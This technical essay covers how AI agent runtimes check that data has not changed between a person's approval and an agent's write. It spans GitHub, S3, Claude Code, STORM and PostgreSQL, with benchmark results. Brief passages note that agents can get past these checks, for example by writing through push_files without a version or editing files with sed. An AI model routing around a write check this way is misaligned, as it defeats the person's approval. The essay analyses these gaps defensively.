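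A second merge route runs in the background. If the runtime omits `sha` on this route, GitHub uses the head at the time of the request and cancels the merge if anyone pushes a commit before it runs. This default doesn't ensure that the merged version is the one the person approved. If the person reviewed the code at 9:10, a colleague pushed a commit at 9:20 and the runtime requested the merge at 9:31, GitHub could merge the 9:20 version, which the person never saw. This route can also merge a stack, a series of pull requests that build on one another. Merging one also merges all those below it, but `sha` refers only to the head of the one requested, so the runtime would need to check the others separately.

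Gitea, a code-hosting program that organisations can run themselves, avoids this mistake with its merge button. Thornton's *Abort merge if head has been updated before pressing merge* made the merge page send the head it displayed, and Gitea cancels the merge if the head has changed by the time the person clicks.

### Amazon S3: optional until the owner requires it

Amazon S3 stores files as objects. A write can carry `If-Match` with the object's ETag, or `If-None-Match: *` for a new object. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* also covers large files uploaded in parts. S3 checks the condition when the program completes the upload, so it still refuses the upload if a colleague has written to the object in the meantime.

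If-Match requires permission to read the object as well as to write it, so an administrator who gives an agent write-only access as a precaution also prevents it from making this check.

If a colleague has deleted the object, the conditional write fails with a 404. AWS advises uploading the object again, which is sensible when the deletion just happened to coincide with the write. But if the colleague deleted a price list because it was wrong, an automatic second upload would bring it back under an approval given before the deletion.

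In November 2024, AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* announced that bucket owners could make these conditions compulsory. Owners do so with the `s3:if-match` and `s3:if-none-match` keys, described in AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets*. They can also require If-Match for deletions, and S3 then answers a deletion without it with 403 Access Denied, according to AWS's *Enforce conditional deletes on Amazon S3 buckets*. A runtime could easily treat that 403 as a permission failure by the agent. HTTP has a more specific status code, 428, for requests that lack a required condition.

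A runtime that works with all four services has to recognise a stale state in several forms.

| Operation | Field | What the service compares | Response to a mismatch | Optional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar: update or delete an event | `If-Match` | The event's ETag | 412 | Yes |
| Docs: edit or refuse | `requiredRevisionId` | The document's latest revision | 400 | Yes |
| Docs: edit or merge | `targetRevisionId` | The document's latest revision | Merge, or 400 if the ID is too old | Yes |
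| GitHub: update or delete a file | `sha` | A hash of the file's contents | An error, such as 409 | No |
| GitHub: merge a pull request | `sha` | The head of the proposed branch | 409 | Yes |
| GitHub: bring a pull request's branch up to date | `expected_head_sha` | The head of the proposed branch | 422 | Yes |
| S3: replace an object | `If-Match` | The object's ETag | 412 | Yes, unless the owner requires it |

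The codes also have other meanings. In GitHub's background merge, a 409 means someone has already requested a merge of the same pull request, perhaps with different options. The reply contains the identifier of that earlier request, so a runtime that uses that identifier would be tracking somebody else's merge.

### Whether agents' tools pass the version on

Agents often reach these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools. An MCP server publishes a list of tools and their parameters, and turns the model's calls into requests to the service. The November 2025 version of the protocol has no standard field for a precondition, so a version token reaches the service only if the server's developer has provided a parameter for it or the server adds the token itself.

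GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent specify a version for some operations. In version 1.4.0, which GitHub (2026) released in June, `create_or_update_file` has a `sha` parameter for the blob SHA, and the tool that brings a pull request's branch up to date accepts an expected head. But `merge_pull_request` has no such parameter, although GitHub's API does, so an agent using this tool cannot limit a merge to the commit that a person reviewed. The tool for deleting a file takes no hash either, although the API requires one. `push_files`, which writes several files in one commit, also has no version parameter. An agent whose update fails because of an outdated hash could use `push_files` to write the same content without specifying a version.

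The parameter name `sha` is also confusing. In `create_or_update_file` it means the hash of a file's contents, but in `get_file_contents` it means the hash of a commit. A model that copies the value from one call to the other will send the wrong kind of hash.

One tool both creates and updates files, so its parameter list marks `sha` as optional, and only the description explains that existing files need it. In *Update create_or_update_file SHA Arg Description*, LuluBeatson (2025) reworded the description to say this in July 2025, after an agent had tried to update a file without the hash. LuluBeatson also mentioned a related plan to let agents get the hash from the file-reading tool. If creating and updating were separate tools, the server could require `sha` for updates.

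Glean, a company that sells workplace search and agents, offers a similar action for GitHub files. If the agent omits the SHA, Glean fetches the current one and sends it. As with an ETag fetched just before a PUT, the required precondition then catches only changes made between Glean's fetch and the write. Glean warns that omitting the SHA "may overwrite concurrent changes" and recommends always including it when an agent reads a file, changes it and writes it back. Yet for a mismatch, its troubleshooting guidance recommends getting the latest SHA and retrying, or leaving the SHA out, and neither option includes checking whether the approved change still makes sense.

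### Should the version field be compulsory?

A required field slows agents down and gives them more ways to fail. The agent has to read the target first, keep the token through what may be a long conversation, and copy it exactly. A GitHub hash has 40 characters, and one wrong character blocks a legitimate write. Changing ten files takes ten hashes. An agent that is only adding a line to a log also has to handle refusals that protect nobody.

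However, models and programmers tend to leave out optional fields. The agent that omitted GitHub's hash could not overwrite an existing file, because the API requires one. In Google Calendar or an ordinary S3 bucket, the same omission lets the write through, and the success response doesn't show that the check was missing. An unnecessary error is easier to notice and fix than a lost edit, which is a reason to make the field compulsory for replacing or deleting existing data. Adding a comment or a new log entry seldom needs one.

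The runtime can avoid much of this overhead by storing the token and attaching it to the write. The model's tool call stays short, and the model can't miscopy the hash or swap in a newer one. But the write call still needs a parameter that accepts the token. `merge_pull_request` doesn't have one, so the runtime would have to bypass the MCP tool and call GitHub's API directly. Reading the head just before calling the tool wouldn't be enough, because the head could still change between the read and the merge.

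## Coding agents: checking that a file has not changed since it was read

When a coding agent runs on a programmer's own computer, its runtime reads and writes the files itself. It can therefore record what a file looked like at each read and check for changes before each edit, without involving the model or relying on a service's API for a version token. The code editor Zed, for example, added such a check to its agent in *Fix stale edits*. The check is useful even when nobody else is working on the project, because many programmers use a formatter, a program that tidies a file's layout whenever someone saves it.

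### What Claude Code checks before an edit

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. To change a file with its Edit tool, Claude supplies the existing text as `old_string` and the new text as `new_string`. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an analysis of a version from before July 2026, describes these steps:

1. Claude reads the file, and the runtime stores the contents and the time.
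2. Claude proposes an edit. The runtime refuses if Claude has not read the file, or has read only part of it.
3. The runtime looks at the file's modification time, which the operating system updates whenever a program writes to the file. If it is later than the read, the runtime compares the contents too. If they differ, it refuses the edit, and no permission prompt appears.
4. Otherwise, the person sees the proposed change and approves or rejects it.
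5. After an approval, the runtime repeats the comparison and then writes the file immediately.

The check in step 3 spares the person from reviewing an edit that is bound to fail. The check in step 5 compares the file with what Claude read before the prompt appeared, so the runtime refuses the edit if someone saves a different version while the prompt is open.

Claude Code has had a looser rule since version 2.1.208, which came out on 13 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude can now edit a file that has changed since it was read if `old_string` matches the current contents exactly and in only one place, and Claude Code can read the file without asking permission. The tool's reply includes a notice that the file contains other changes. If the text no longer matches, Claude has to read the file again.

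Anthropic doesn't say whether this rule is the same before and after the permission prompt. If it is, a change made elsewhere in the file while the person is deciding no longer stops the edit. Permission prompts never time out, so the person could take hours to decide.

The requirement to read the file first is looser too. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must still do so, but newer models can edit an unread file if reading it would not need permission. Anthropic's changelog (2026) shows that in May, viewing the first or last lines of a file began to count as reading it. In June, so did searching it with `grep`, which may show Claude only the lines that contain a particular word.

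Often no person sees the edit. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code starts in auto mode, where a classifier decides most permission requests. The time a person takes to decide on an edit therefore matters mainly for those who switch to manual mode.

### Modification time, hash or matching text

Suppose a shop keeps its promotions in a file:

```
applies_to = "clearance lamps"
start_date = "2026-12-10"
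discount_percent = 10
```

The agent proposes changing `discount_percent = 10` to `discount_percent = 30`, and a person approves, because the shop wants to get rid of its clearance stock. While they are deciding, a colleague changes the first line to `applies_to = "all lamps"`. The text to be replaced is still there, exactly once, so a tool that checks only that text makes the edit:

```
applies_to = "all lamps"
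start_date = "2026-12-10"
discount_percent = 30
```

The shop now sells every lamp at 30% off. No update was lost, because the tool replaced one line of the current file and kept the colleague's change. Anthropic says that matching against the current contents "keeps this safe". Matching does protect the colleague's work, but it doesn't ensure that the approval still applies to the changed file.

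Here is how three kinds of token would handle this change and some others, if the runtime used each of them alone:

| What happens after the read | Modification time | Hash of the whole file | Text to be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague changes `applies_to` | Refused | Refused | Edit made |
| The colleague changes the discount to 20 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| The colleague changes it to 20 and back to 10 | Refused | Edit made | Edit made |
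| A formatter adds a blank line at the end | Refused | Refused | Edit made |
| A backup program changes only the file's date | Refused | Edit made | Edit made |

Checking the modification time takes the least work, because the runtime doesn't have to open the file. It detects the ABA change in the third row, but it also causes the most false blocks. On Windows, antivirus and cloud storage programs often update a file's date without changing its contents, which is why the older Claude Code compared the contents as well. The check can also miss a real change, because in the analysis's outline only a later date counts. If someone replaced the file with an older copy that kept its original date, the edit would go through.

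A check that compares hashes or full contents is unaffected by modification times. But it treats an added blank line the same as a change to `applies_to`, so an agent working alongside a formatter will have many edits refused needlessly. Some tools let the caller choose what to check. The edit tool in lean_ctx's *ctx_edit.rs*, for example, has optional fields for the expected hash, size and modification time.

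Matching the text causes the fewest false blocks. It is a condition check on one fragment of the file, and its weakness is that the model usually chooses the fragment to locate the edit, not to cover everything the decision depends on. If `old_string` had contained all three lines, the colleague's change would have stopped the edit. Permission prompts usually show a few lines around the change, so a runtime could require those lines to match too. This would block the edit if the text the person saw had changed, but still allow changes further away.

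Claude Code instead relies on Claude to read the file again before later edits that depend on the surrounding text. *SWE-Touch* (2026) casts doubt on whether models do this reliably. It tested nine models on programming tasks in which a simulated user made a conflicting edit partway through. The edits lowered the average share of solved tasks by 7.7 percentage points, and 63.3% of the failed runs still contained the user's conflicting code at the end. Some agents missed the change, and others kept it or revised it without checking the behaviour it affected. In any case, a notice that arrives after the write is too late to inform the person's decision to approve it.

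### The gap that remains on disk

An ordinary file system has no counterpart to If-Match. A program can check a file's modification date or contents and then write to it, but it can't ask the operating system to write only if the contents are still the same. Another program can therefore save the file between the last check and the write.

Claude Code's programmers kept this gap short, and in a code comment they ask for no asynchronous operations between the second check and the write, "to preserve atomicity". An asynchronous operation lets other tasks in the same program run while it waits, so avoiding them keeps Claude Code's other tasks from running during the gap. Editors and formatters are separate programs, so they can still change the file in that time. If the gap lasts a millisecond and other programs save the file at random once a minute, about one edit in 60,000 will collide with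 a save.

Two common techniques can still overwrite a change made between the check and the write. A program can write the new version to a temporary file and rename it over the old one, which prevents anyone from reading a half-written file, but the rename replaces whatever is there. It can also lock the file, but on Linux and macOS such locks are normally advisory, so they only affect programs that check for them, and most editors don't.

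OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, keeps one lock per file so that two of its own writes to a file can't overlap (Bui, 2026, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*). The lock doesn't stop other programs from writing to the file.

OpenDev also records the clock time whenever the agent reads a file, and refuses an edit if the file's modification time is more than 50 milliseconds later. The edit tool makes this check after the person approves the edit, so the check covers the time the person spends deciding. But as Bui describes it, OpenDev has no earlier check like Claude Code's, so a person may review an edit that OpenDev then refuses.

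### Retry loops

Comparing the time of a read with a file's modification time works only if the clocks that set them agree. They may not agree on a network drive, where the file server can set the modification time, or in WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows. If the server's clock is five minutes fast, a file saved just before the agent reads it appears to have changed after the read. The agent's write is refused and it is told to read the file again, but when it does so and retries, the write is refused for the same reason.

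*Eliminate stale file race condition* (anandgupta42, 2026) fixed this problem in April 2026 in another coding agent, which also recorded the clock time and allowed a tolerance of 50 milliseconds. The fault accounted for 54% of the 4,500 validation errors the agent had logged in two days. Twelve sessions had gone into loops, and in one the agent tried to edit the same file 782 times.

The fix records the file's own modification time at the read, so both times come from the same clock. It also raises the tolerance to two seconds, which seems to do more harm than good. A formatter often rewrites a file within a second of a save, and if the agent reads the file after the save but before the rewrite, the check will now miss the formatter's change. Since both times come from one clock, the runtime could probably require them to be equal.

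Loops also happen when the clocks agree, because the agent sends the same edit again without rereading the file. Developers have proposed that the runtime reread the file automatically, wait briefly for formatters to finish, and give up or ask the user after about three failures. The content of the refusal notice also matters, as the database tests in the next section show. A limit on attempts is the safest of these remedies because it ends the loop whatever the cause.

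Until November 2026, if Claude reread an unchanged file, Claude Code returned a short note that nothing had changed instead of the contents. Anthropic then removed the note, so rereading now returns the contents. This should help in long sessions, where the runtime may have replaced the earlier text with a summary, leaving Claude without the exact text to copy into `old_string`.

Automatic rereading has the same problem as any blind retry of an approved write, because the new edit may be based on lines that the person never saw. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes something similar for shared web pages that Claude publishes for a team. If a colleague has published a newer version, Claude Code refuses to overwrite it, and Claude merges its changes into that version. An approval of Claude's original page doesn't cover the merged one.

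### Checking every file the agent has read

These checks all cover only the file the agent is about to change. Code in one file often depends on code in another, so an edit can be wrong even if the edited file has not changed since the agent read it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) extends the check to everything the agent has read. In its system, STORM, a manager agent divides a programming job among several engineer agents that all work in the same folder.

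STORM gives each file a version number, which starts at 1 and rises by one with every write. Each read returns the number along with the contents. STORM records both the file and the number in the agent's read snapshot, *S*. When the agent writes to any file, STORM accepts the write only if

*v*ᵒᵇˢ(*g*) = *v*ᶜᵘʳ(*g*) for every file *g* in *S*,

where *v*ᵒᵇˢ is the version the agent saw and *v*ᶜᵘʳ is the current one. This is Kung and Robinson's rule that nobody may have written to anything the transaction read, with version numbers in place of lists of old writes.

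Suppose one agent has read `checkout.py` at version 3 and `tax.py` at version 5, and is editing `checkout.py` to call a function in `tax.py`. Another agent renames that function, which raises `tax.py` to version 6. When the first agent tries to write `checkout.py`, STORM refuses the write. A check of `checkout.py` alone would have allowed it, because that file is still at version 3, and the call to the old function name would have broken the program.

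When STORM refuses a write, it returns the current contents of the target file and a list of the other files that have changed, with their old and new version numbers. If the target itself has changed, STORM adds a line-by-line comparison with the version the agent last read. The agent can then revise its edit without rereading everything. An approval screen could use the same information to show the person what has changed since they last looked.

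STORM also briefly reserves the target file for the agent whose write it refused. Without the reservation, two agents could keep invalidating each other's edits. Kung and Robinson solved the same problem by stopping all other transactions, whereas STORM holds up work on only one file.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python projects from which the benchmark's designers had removed the working code. The agents had to rewrite that code so that the projects' own tests passed. Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a single agent and with a team in which each agent worked in a separate copy of the project and the manager merged the copies afterwards. The first figure in each cell is the average pass rate per project, and the second is the share of all tests passed, which depends mostly on the largest projects.

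| Model | Single agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% / 20.7% | 63.8% / 24.6% | 82.5% / 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% / 34.0% | 57.4% / 16.7% | 70.5% / 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% / 26.8% | 44.0% / 18.5% | 63.2% / 32.3% |

STORM beat separate copies in every comparison. With all three models, it also passed more tests in total than a single agent did, but its average per project was higher only with Claude.

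Much of the gain may come from comments rather than version checks. STORM's agents also had to write a short comment above each block of code explaining its purpose, for other agents to take into account. When Liu and colleagues removed these comments and kept the checks, Claude's scores fell to 70.9% and 26.6%. This reduced its lead over separate copies from 18.7 and 21.6 percentage points to 7.1 and 2.0. The remaining lead isn't due to the checks alone, because agents in a shared folder also see each other's work as soon as they read a file.

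STORM's design makes false blocks likely, though the experiments don't show how many refusals were false blocks. STORM refuses a write if another agent has changed a different function in the same file, or anything at all in a file the agent once opened. Suppose an agent has read 20 files, other agents change each of them once an hour on average, and a person takes five minutes to approve an edit. The chance that at least one of the files changes during the approval is about 81%, compared with 8% for the target file alone. STORM's agents had no human approvals to wait for, so they could retry at once.

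Agents can also bypass the check by changing a file with a shell command such as `sed`, because STORM controls only its own file editor. STORM detects such changes afterwards but can't prevent them.

### One approval for a whole batch

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) also checks for conflicts, but only once, when the agent has finished. Each agent works in a private copy of the project, where it can edit files and run tests without asking anyone. It then asks to commit all its changes to the real project together, and a person approves or rejects the batch.

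At that point Aegis OS compares three versions of each file the agent changed: the baseline (the file as it was when the agent's copy last matched the project), the live file, and the agent's version.

- If the live file still equals the baseline, the agent's version replaces it.
- If someone else has changed different lines, Aegis OS merges the two sets of changes.
- If both have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it cancels the whole batch, leaves every live file alone, and tells the agent which lines conflict.

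The all-or-nothing rule prevents half-applied batches, which could leave the project in a state that neither the agent nor the person intended. Aegis OS detected the conflict in all ten trials where two agents changed the same line.

Merging can still combine edits that don't work together, so Aegis OS can run a command, such as a compiler, on the merged code before changing the live files. In ten further trials, one agent renamed a function while another added a call to the old name elsewhere in the file. The compiler caught the error in all ten. It would not catch the lamp discount, because code that takes 30% off all lamps is valid.

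Aegis OS is mainly meant to reduce the number of approvals. Zhao counted the prompts in 50 scripted tasks and used the logs of 52 real sessions to calculate how many prompts each rule would have produced.

| When the runtime asks | Scripted tasks (1,500 tool calls) | Real sessions (28,087 tool calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Before every change | 860 | 14,974 |
| Before anything not on a list of permitted actions | 680 | 8,016 |
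| Before each commit | 50 | 1,397 |
| When no lease covers the action | 1 | 315 |

A lease is permission for a type of action over a fixed period, such as all commits in the next hour.

People who see hundreds of prompts tend to approve them without reading, so one careful review of a finished batch may well be better than 17 hurried ones. Zhao estimated that people would spend 4.2 minutes on approvals instead of 71.7, but that assumes five seconds per prompt in both cases, and reviewing a whole task's changes takes longer than that.

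Batching also lengthens the check-use gap, which now starts when the agent copies the project. The three-way comparison protects other people's edits throughout that period, but it doesn't ensure that the final result matches what the person saw when approving it. Aegis OS appears to merge in other people's latest changes after the approval, so the final result may differ from the approved batch.

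With a lease, the person approves commits that the agent hasn't written yet, so there is no reviewed state to compare with the live one. Even during a lease, Aegis OS prompts the person about files that can run code automatically, such as build scripts. But an agent with a one-hour lease could change the shop's discount without anyone reviewing the change.

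## Database version checks and conditions, tested in PostgreSQL

Unlike an ordinary file system, a database can make a write depend on the data already stored. The condition and the change go in the same statement, written in SQL, the language most programs use to query and edit databases. The examples here use PostgreSQL, an open-source database that Zheng and colleagues used to test version checks against condition checks.

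### The check inside UPDATE

Suppose the shop's `products` table has a version column, and the lamp was at version 17 when the person saw its price. After the approval, the runtime sends:

```
UPDATE products
SET price = 45, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 123 AND version = 17;
```

The `WHERE` clause selects the rows to change. If the lamp's row is still at version 17, PostgreSQL updates it and returns `UPDATE 1`. If a colleague has since edited the row, no row matches and PostgreSQL returns `UPDATE 0`.

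PostgreSQL's *UPDATE* reference page notes that a count of zero "is not considered an error", so the runtime has to check the count. If it only watches for error messages, it will wrongly tell the approver that the price is now 45. The count can be zero because someone edited or deleted the lamp, because the runtime sent the wrong product number, or because a trigger (code that the database runs automatically when a row changes) suppressed the update. Adding `RETURNING version` to the statement makes PostgreSQL send back the new version number if the update succeeds. The runtime needs that number when the same approval covers a second write to the row.

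The check still works when two updates arrive at almost the same moment. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes what happens in Read Committed, the default mode:

1. The colleague's update starts changing the price to 40 and the version to 18.
2. The runtime's update finds the row, which still appears to be at version 17, and waits for the colleague's transaction to finish.
3. The colleague's transaction commits.
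4. PostgreSQL tests the runtime's `WHERE` clause again on the new row. The version is now 18, so the runtime gets `UPDATE 0`.

A condition check uses the same statement but names facts instead of a version:

```
UPDATE products
SET price = 45, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 123
  AND price = 50
  AND (minimum_price IS NULL OR minimum_price <= 45);
```

If someone corrects the spelling of the lamp's description, this write still goes through. The statement raises the version number anyway, because other programs may rely on it.

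The `IS NULL` part is easy to forget. In SQL, NULL stands for a missing value, and comparing it with 45 gives neither true nor false. An update changes only rows where the whole condition is true, so without `IS NULL` the runtime would wrongly block every price change to a product that has no minimum price. A condition that leaves out a relevant fact can wrongly allow a write, which is harder to notice.

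### Locks and serializable transactions

Some checks don't fit in a `WHERE` clause, for example a pricing rule that the shop has written in another programming language. The runtime can lock the row instead, and do the checking itself while it holds the lock:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT price, minimum_price FROM products
  WHERE id = 123 FOR UPDATE;
-- the runtime compares these values with the approval screen
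UPDATE products SET price = 45, version = version + 1
  WHERE id = 123;
COMMIT;
```

With `FOR UPDATE`, other transactions can still read the row but must wait until this one ends to change it. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, they wait indefinitely unless there is a deadlock, so it is "a bad idea" to keep a transaction open while waiting for user input. The runtime should therefore begin the transaction after the person clicks. The lock then lasts a few milliseconds, and the comparison with the values on the screen checks for changes made in the 21 minutes before the lock.

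PostgreSQL's strictest mode, SERIALIZABLE, guarantees that several transactions produce a result they could have produced by running one after another. Like Kung and Robinson's scheme, it lets transactions proceed and aborts one of them if their reads and writes conflict in a way that would break this guarantee.

Serializable mode doesn't check whether data has changed since a person reviewed it. Suppose a person sees a price of 50 at 9:10 and approves lowering it to 45. By 9:31 the price is 40, and a serializable transaction starts, reads it and sets it to 45. No other transaction is running, so there is no conflict and the price goes up. PostgreSQL can't connect this transaction to the one that read the price at 9:10, which has already ended. The write still needs `price = 50` or `version = 17` in its `WHERE` clause. Serializable mode's guarantees also hold only among serializable transactions,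 so they don't cover a colleague's program that uses the default mode.

When PostgreSQL aborts a transaction for this reason, it returns error code 40001. PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* advises repeating the complete transaction, including the logic that chose the values, and gives this as the reason PostgreSQL does not retry automatically. For an approved write, that logic included a person's judgement. The runtime can still retry without asking for approval again if the transaction includes the original condition, because the retry then changes data only if the lamp still costs 50.

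### Conditions in DynamoDB

Amazon's DynamoDB, which is not an SQL database, has condition expressions that work like the `WHERE` clauses above. A program adds a condition such as `Version = 17` or `price = 50` to its update. If the condition is false, DynamoDB returns a `ConditionalCheckFailedException` error, which is harder to overlook than PostgreSQL's report that zero rows were updated.

The example in AWS's *Optimistic locking with version number* records fruit sales. It reads the stock, subtracts the quantity bought, and writes the result only if the version is unchanged. If the check fails, it reads the item again and retries with the new version, up to three attempts in all. Suppose there are 10 bananas and a customer orders 8, but another customer buys 5 first. The first attempt fails. The retry reads a stock of 5, subtracts 8 and stores −3, because it checks only the version, which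 is now current. The condition `QuantityLeft >= 8` would have prevented the sale and made the version unnecessary for this update.

AWS's help page for the error suggests that developers "turn off optimistic locking" or make sure that the program's version number matches the server's. Either change would let a stale approval through if applied to an approved write. Its other suggestion, setting `ReturnValuesOnConditionCheckFailure` to `ALL_OLD`, is more useful. DynamoDB then returns the item's current values with the refusal, so the runtime can show the approver what changed without reading the item again.

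DynamoDB can also copy a table across several regions, as a global table. AWS warns that when updates are simultaneous, the last writer wins. Two regions could each accept a write based on version 17, and one write would later disappear even though both had passed their checks.

### Harmless and invalidating changes in pairs

A version check refuses some writes unnecessarily, and a condition check may allow writes it should refuse. Zheng and colleagues built ShiftGuard, a benchmark released in September 2026 and revised in December, to measure both errors. It pairs invalidating changes with harmless ones for each of sixteen operations on computing infrastructure.

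One of the operations promotes a snapshot, which means putting a saved copy of some data into service. In simplified form, with a condition check, the write looks like this:

```
UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 8
  AND status = 'ready'
  AND approval = 'granted'
  AND promoted = false
  AND checksum_ok = true;
```

The four conditions correspond to the kinds of clause that the benchmark uses: operational status, policy, duplicates and data integrity. Suppose that the agent reads the snapshot at version 17, and then one of these things happens before its write:

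| Change before the write | Global counter | Row version | Condition check | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an unrelated record | Refused | Written | Written | Written |
| An audit program adds a note to snapshot 8 | Refused | Refused | Written | Written |
| A manager revokes the approval for snapshot 8 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The global counter is a single version number for the whole database that rises with every write. The audit note and the revoked approval each raise the row's version from 17 to 18, so a version check gives the same result for both.

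The agents' proposals came from three small open models (Gemma 4 8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 4B), which produced 1,152 each, or 3,456 in all. Zheng and colleagues froze the proposals and replayed them with every kind of check, so the results don't depend on variation between model runs. They repeated this with 1,152 proposals from a fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, and also ran scripted trials in PostgreSQL without a model. A separate program compared the database's final contents with the operation's requirements.

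The separate checker matters because a condition check would otherwise be judged by its own condition. It only partly solves this problem, because the benchmark defines a harmless change as one that leaves the declared condition true. A correctly written condition check would almost never refuse such a change, so its good results on harmless changes were almost certain in advance. The more informative results are how much worse the other checks did and what happened when the condition was incomplete.

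### Results with a change forced into the gap

In the scripted trials, any competing change came at the worst moment, just before the write. Each check was tested in 3,520 trials: 1,600 with an invalidating change, 1,600 with a harmless one and 320 with no change.

| Check | Unsafe writes, all trials | False blocks, harmless changes | Tasks completed safely, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
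| Read again, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global counter | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Row version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Row lock (`FOR UPDATE`) | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

Without a check inside the write, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, because 1,600 of the 3,520 trials had an invalidating change and every one of those failed. The version check refused the write after 80% of harmless changes, because 1,280 of those 1,600 changes touched the same row and the other 320 touched something else. This second rate would be higher on a table where an audit program constantly updates every row, and lower on one where people edit only prices. Zheng and colleagues chose the mixture of changes to compare the checks, and warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often such accidents happen in practice.

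Writing without any check completed 54.5% of tasks safely, compared with 38.1% for the version check, but it made an unsafe write in nearly half the trials. For this mixture of trials, the version check is worth having if an unsafe write is more than about 1.4 times as bad as an unfinished task. Promoting the wrong data easily meets that threshold, but the case is less clear for a shop where a wrong price lasts an hour and every refusal takes up a manager's time.

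The condition check made no mistakes but completed only 74.4% of trials, because after most invalidating changes there was nothing safe left to write. A refusal still counted as a safe completion in 700 of the 1,600 trials with an invalidating change. These seem to include cases where an earlier attempt had already made the intended change, so refusing the repeat left the database in the right state.

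The row lock did best, but that result doesn't apply to approvals. The transaction took the lock before the competing change arrived, so the competing writer had to wait or give up. If the competing writer was a manager revoking the approval, the promotion went ahead because the revocation came too late. To protect an approval in the same way, the runtime would have to hold the lock while the person decides.

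Speed gives little reason to prefer one check to another. With no competing change, the condition check took a median of 0.20 milliseconds, the version check 0.21, the row lock 0.32 and a serializable transaction 0.34. The condition check takes more work to set up and maintain, since somebody has to write a condition for each operation and keep it up to date.

### Results with competing writers running freely

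Zheng and colleagues also let one to sixteen competing writers run freely, with a gap of 0.05 or 0.3 seconds between the agent's read and its write. They ran 400 trials of each check at each setting.

Re-reading and then writing separately looked far better here than in the forced trials. It allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of trials at any setting, while writing without a check allowed them in 66.0% of trials at the busiest setting. The re-read and the write together take about a third of a millisecond, so a competing change rarely happens between them.

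The timed trials also show when a condition check is worth writing. With sixteen writers and a gap of 0.3 seconds, a competing change occurred in about three quarters of the trials. Zheng and colleagues varied the share of these changes that were harmless.

| Share of changes that are harmless | False blocks by the version check, all trials | Completed safely, version check | Completed safely, condition check |
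|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| 30% | 15.8% | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| 50% | 29.2% | 31.0% | 57.8% |
| 70% | 45.5% | 33.5% | 77.8% |

When nine out of ten changes invalidate the write, the two checks perform almost the same, so the simpler version check is the sensible choice. The condition check completes more than twice as many tasks as the version check if most changes are harmless. Someone choosing between them could review a few weeks of a table's history and count how many edits would have changed an approver's mind.

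A long approval can produce an exposure of three quarters even without sixteen busy writers. In the shop, 21 minutes pass between seeing the record and writing to it. If the record changes at random about once every 14 minutes, the chance that it changes in that window is also about three quarters.

The global counter was nearly useless even when there was little competing activity. With one competing writer and a gap of 0.05 seconds, it blocked 92.5% of trials unnecessarily at one setting, although a relevant change occurred during the gap in only 0.2% of trials. Presumably the other writer was changing unrelated data, and each change raised the counter.

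### When the model supplies the version number

A version check needs the version number from the agent's read. The model can write this number into its proposal, or the runtime can record it when the read happens. The check let through unsafe writes on 4.9% of the replayed proposals from the three main models when it used the model's number, and none when it used the runtime's.

Suppose the model reads version 17, and a manager then revokes the approval, which raises the row to version 18. If the model correctly submits 17, the database refuses the write. But the model may submit 18 by mistake, for instance because its own write would create that version. The check then compares 18 with 18 and lets the write through. Without the manager's change, the row would still be at 17, and the same mistake would have caused a refusal. A number that is one too high therefore gets a write through only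 when the row has changed once since the model read it, which is a case the check is meant to block.

Phi-4-mini and Llama had unsafe write rates of 14.7% and 14.8%, respectively. Gemma and Qwen had no unsafe writes, but their safe completion rates were three to five percentage points lower than the runtime's.

Larger models copied the version number more reliably. When Zheng and colleagues collected new proposals on different hardware and added two larger models, the rate of unsafe writes was 1.1% for Qwen3.5 27B and 0.1% for Gemma 4 31B. Llama's rate rose to 31.7%, so a model's error rate can change a lot between setups. The strongest commercial models would probably make even fewer mistakes, but their reliability doesn't matter if the runtime keeps the version number.

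Without any check, using a larger model didn't reduce unsafe writes. Proposals from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma led to unsafe writes in 41.7% of cases, the same rate as the 8-billion-parameter model. Even a more capable model can't account for a change that happens after its last read.

Instructions to be careful didn't help much either. When Zheng and colleagues told the models that their information might be out of date, Gemma and Qwen made as many unsafe proposals as before, and Phi's rate fell only from 34.6% to 30.1%. Asking for more evidence when a model's confidence was low left 39.1% of writes unsafe, compared with 39.3% without it. The models' confidence reflected how well a proposal fitted the information they had, and nothing in that information looked wrong.

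### Conditions with a clause missing

The condition check's result of zero failures depends on the condition being complete. To see how the check fails, Zheng and colleagues damaged the condition in several ways and repeated the 1,600 forced trials with an invalidating change.

| Defect in the condition | What got through | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|---|
| No integrity clause | Nothing, because the duplicate clause covered the same cases | 0% |
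| No duplicate clause | A quarter of the cases where an earlier attempt had worked but the agent couldn't tell | 10.0% |
| No status clause | 81.2% of the cases where the agent had read an outdated status | 16.2% |
| No policy clause | Every policy change made just before the write | 20.0% |
| Clauses applied to the wrong scope | Outdated statuses and policy changes | 36.2% |

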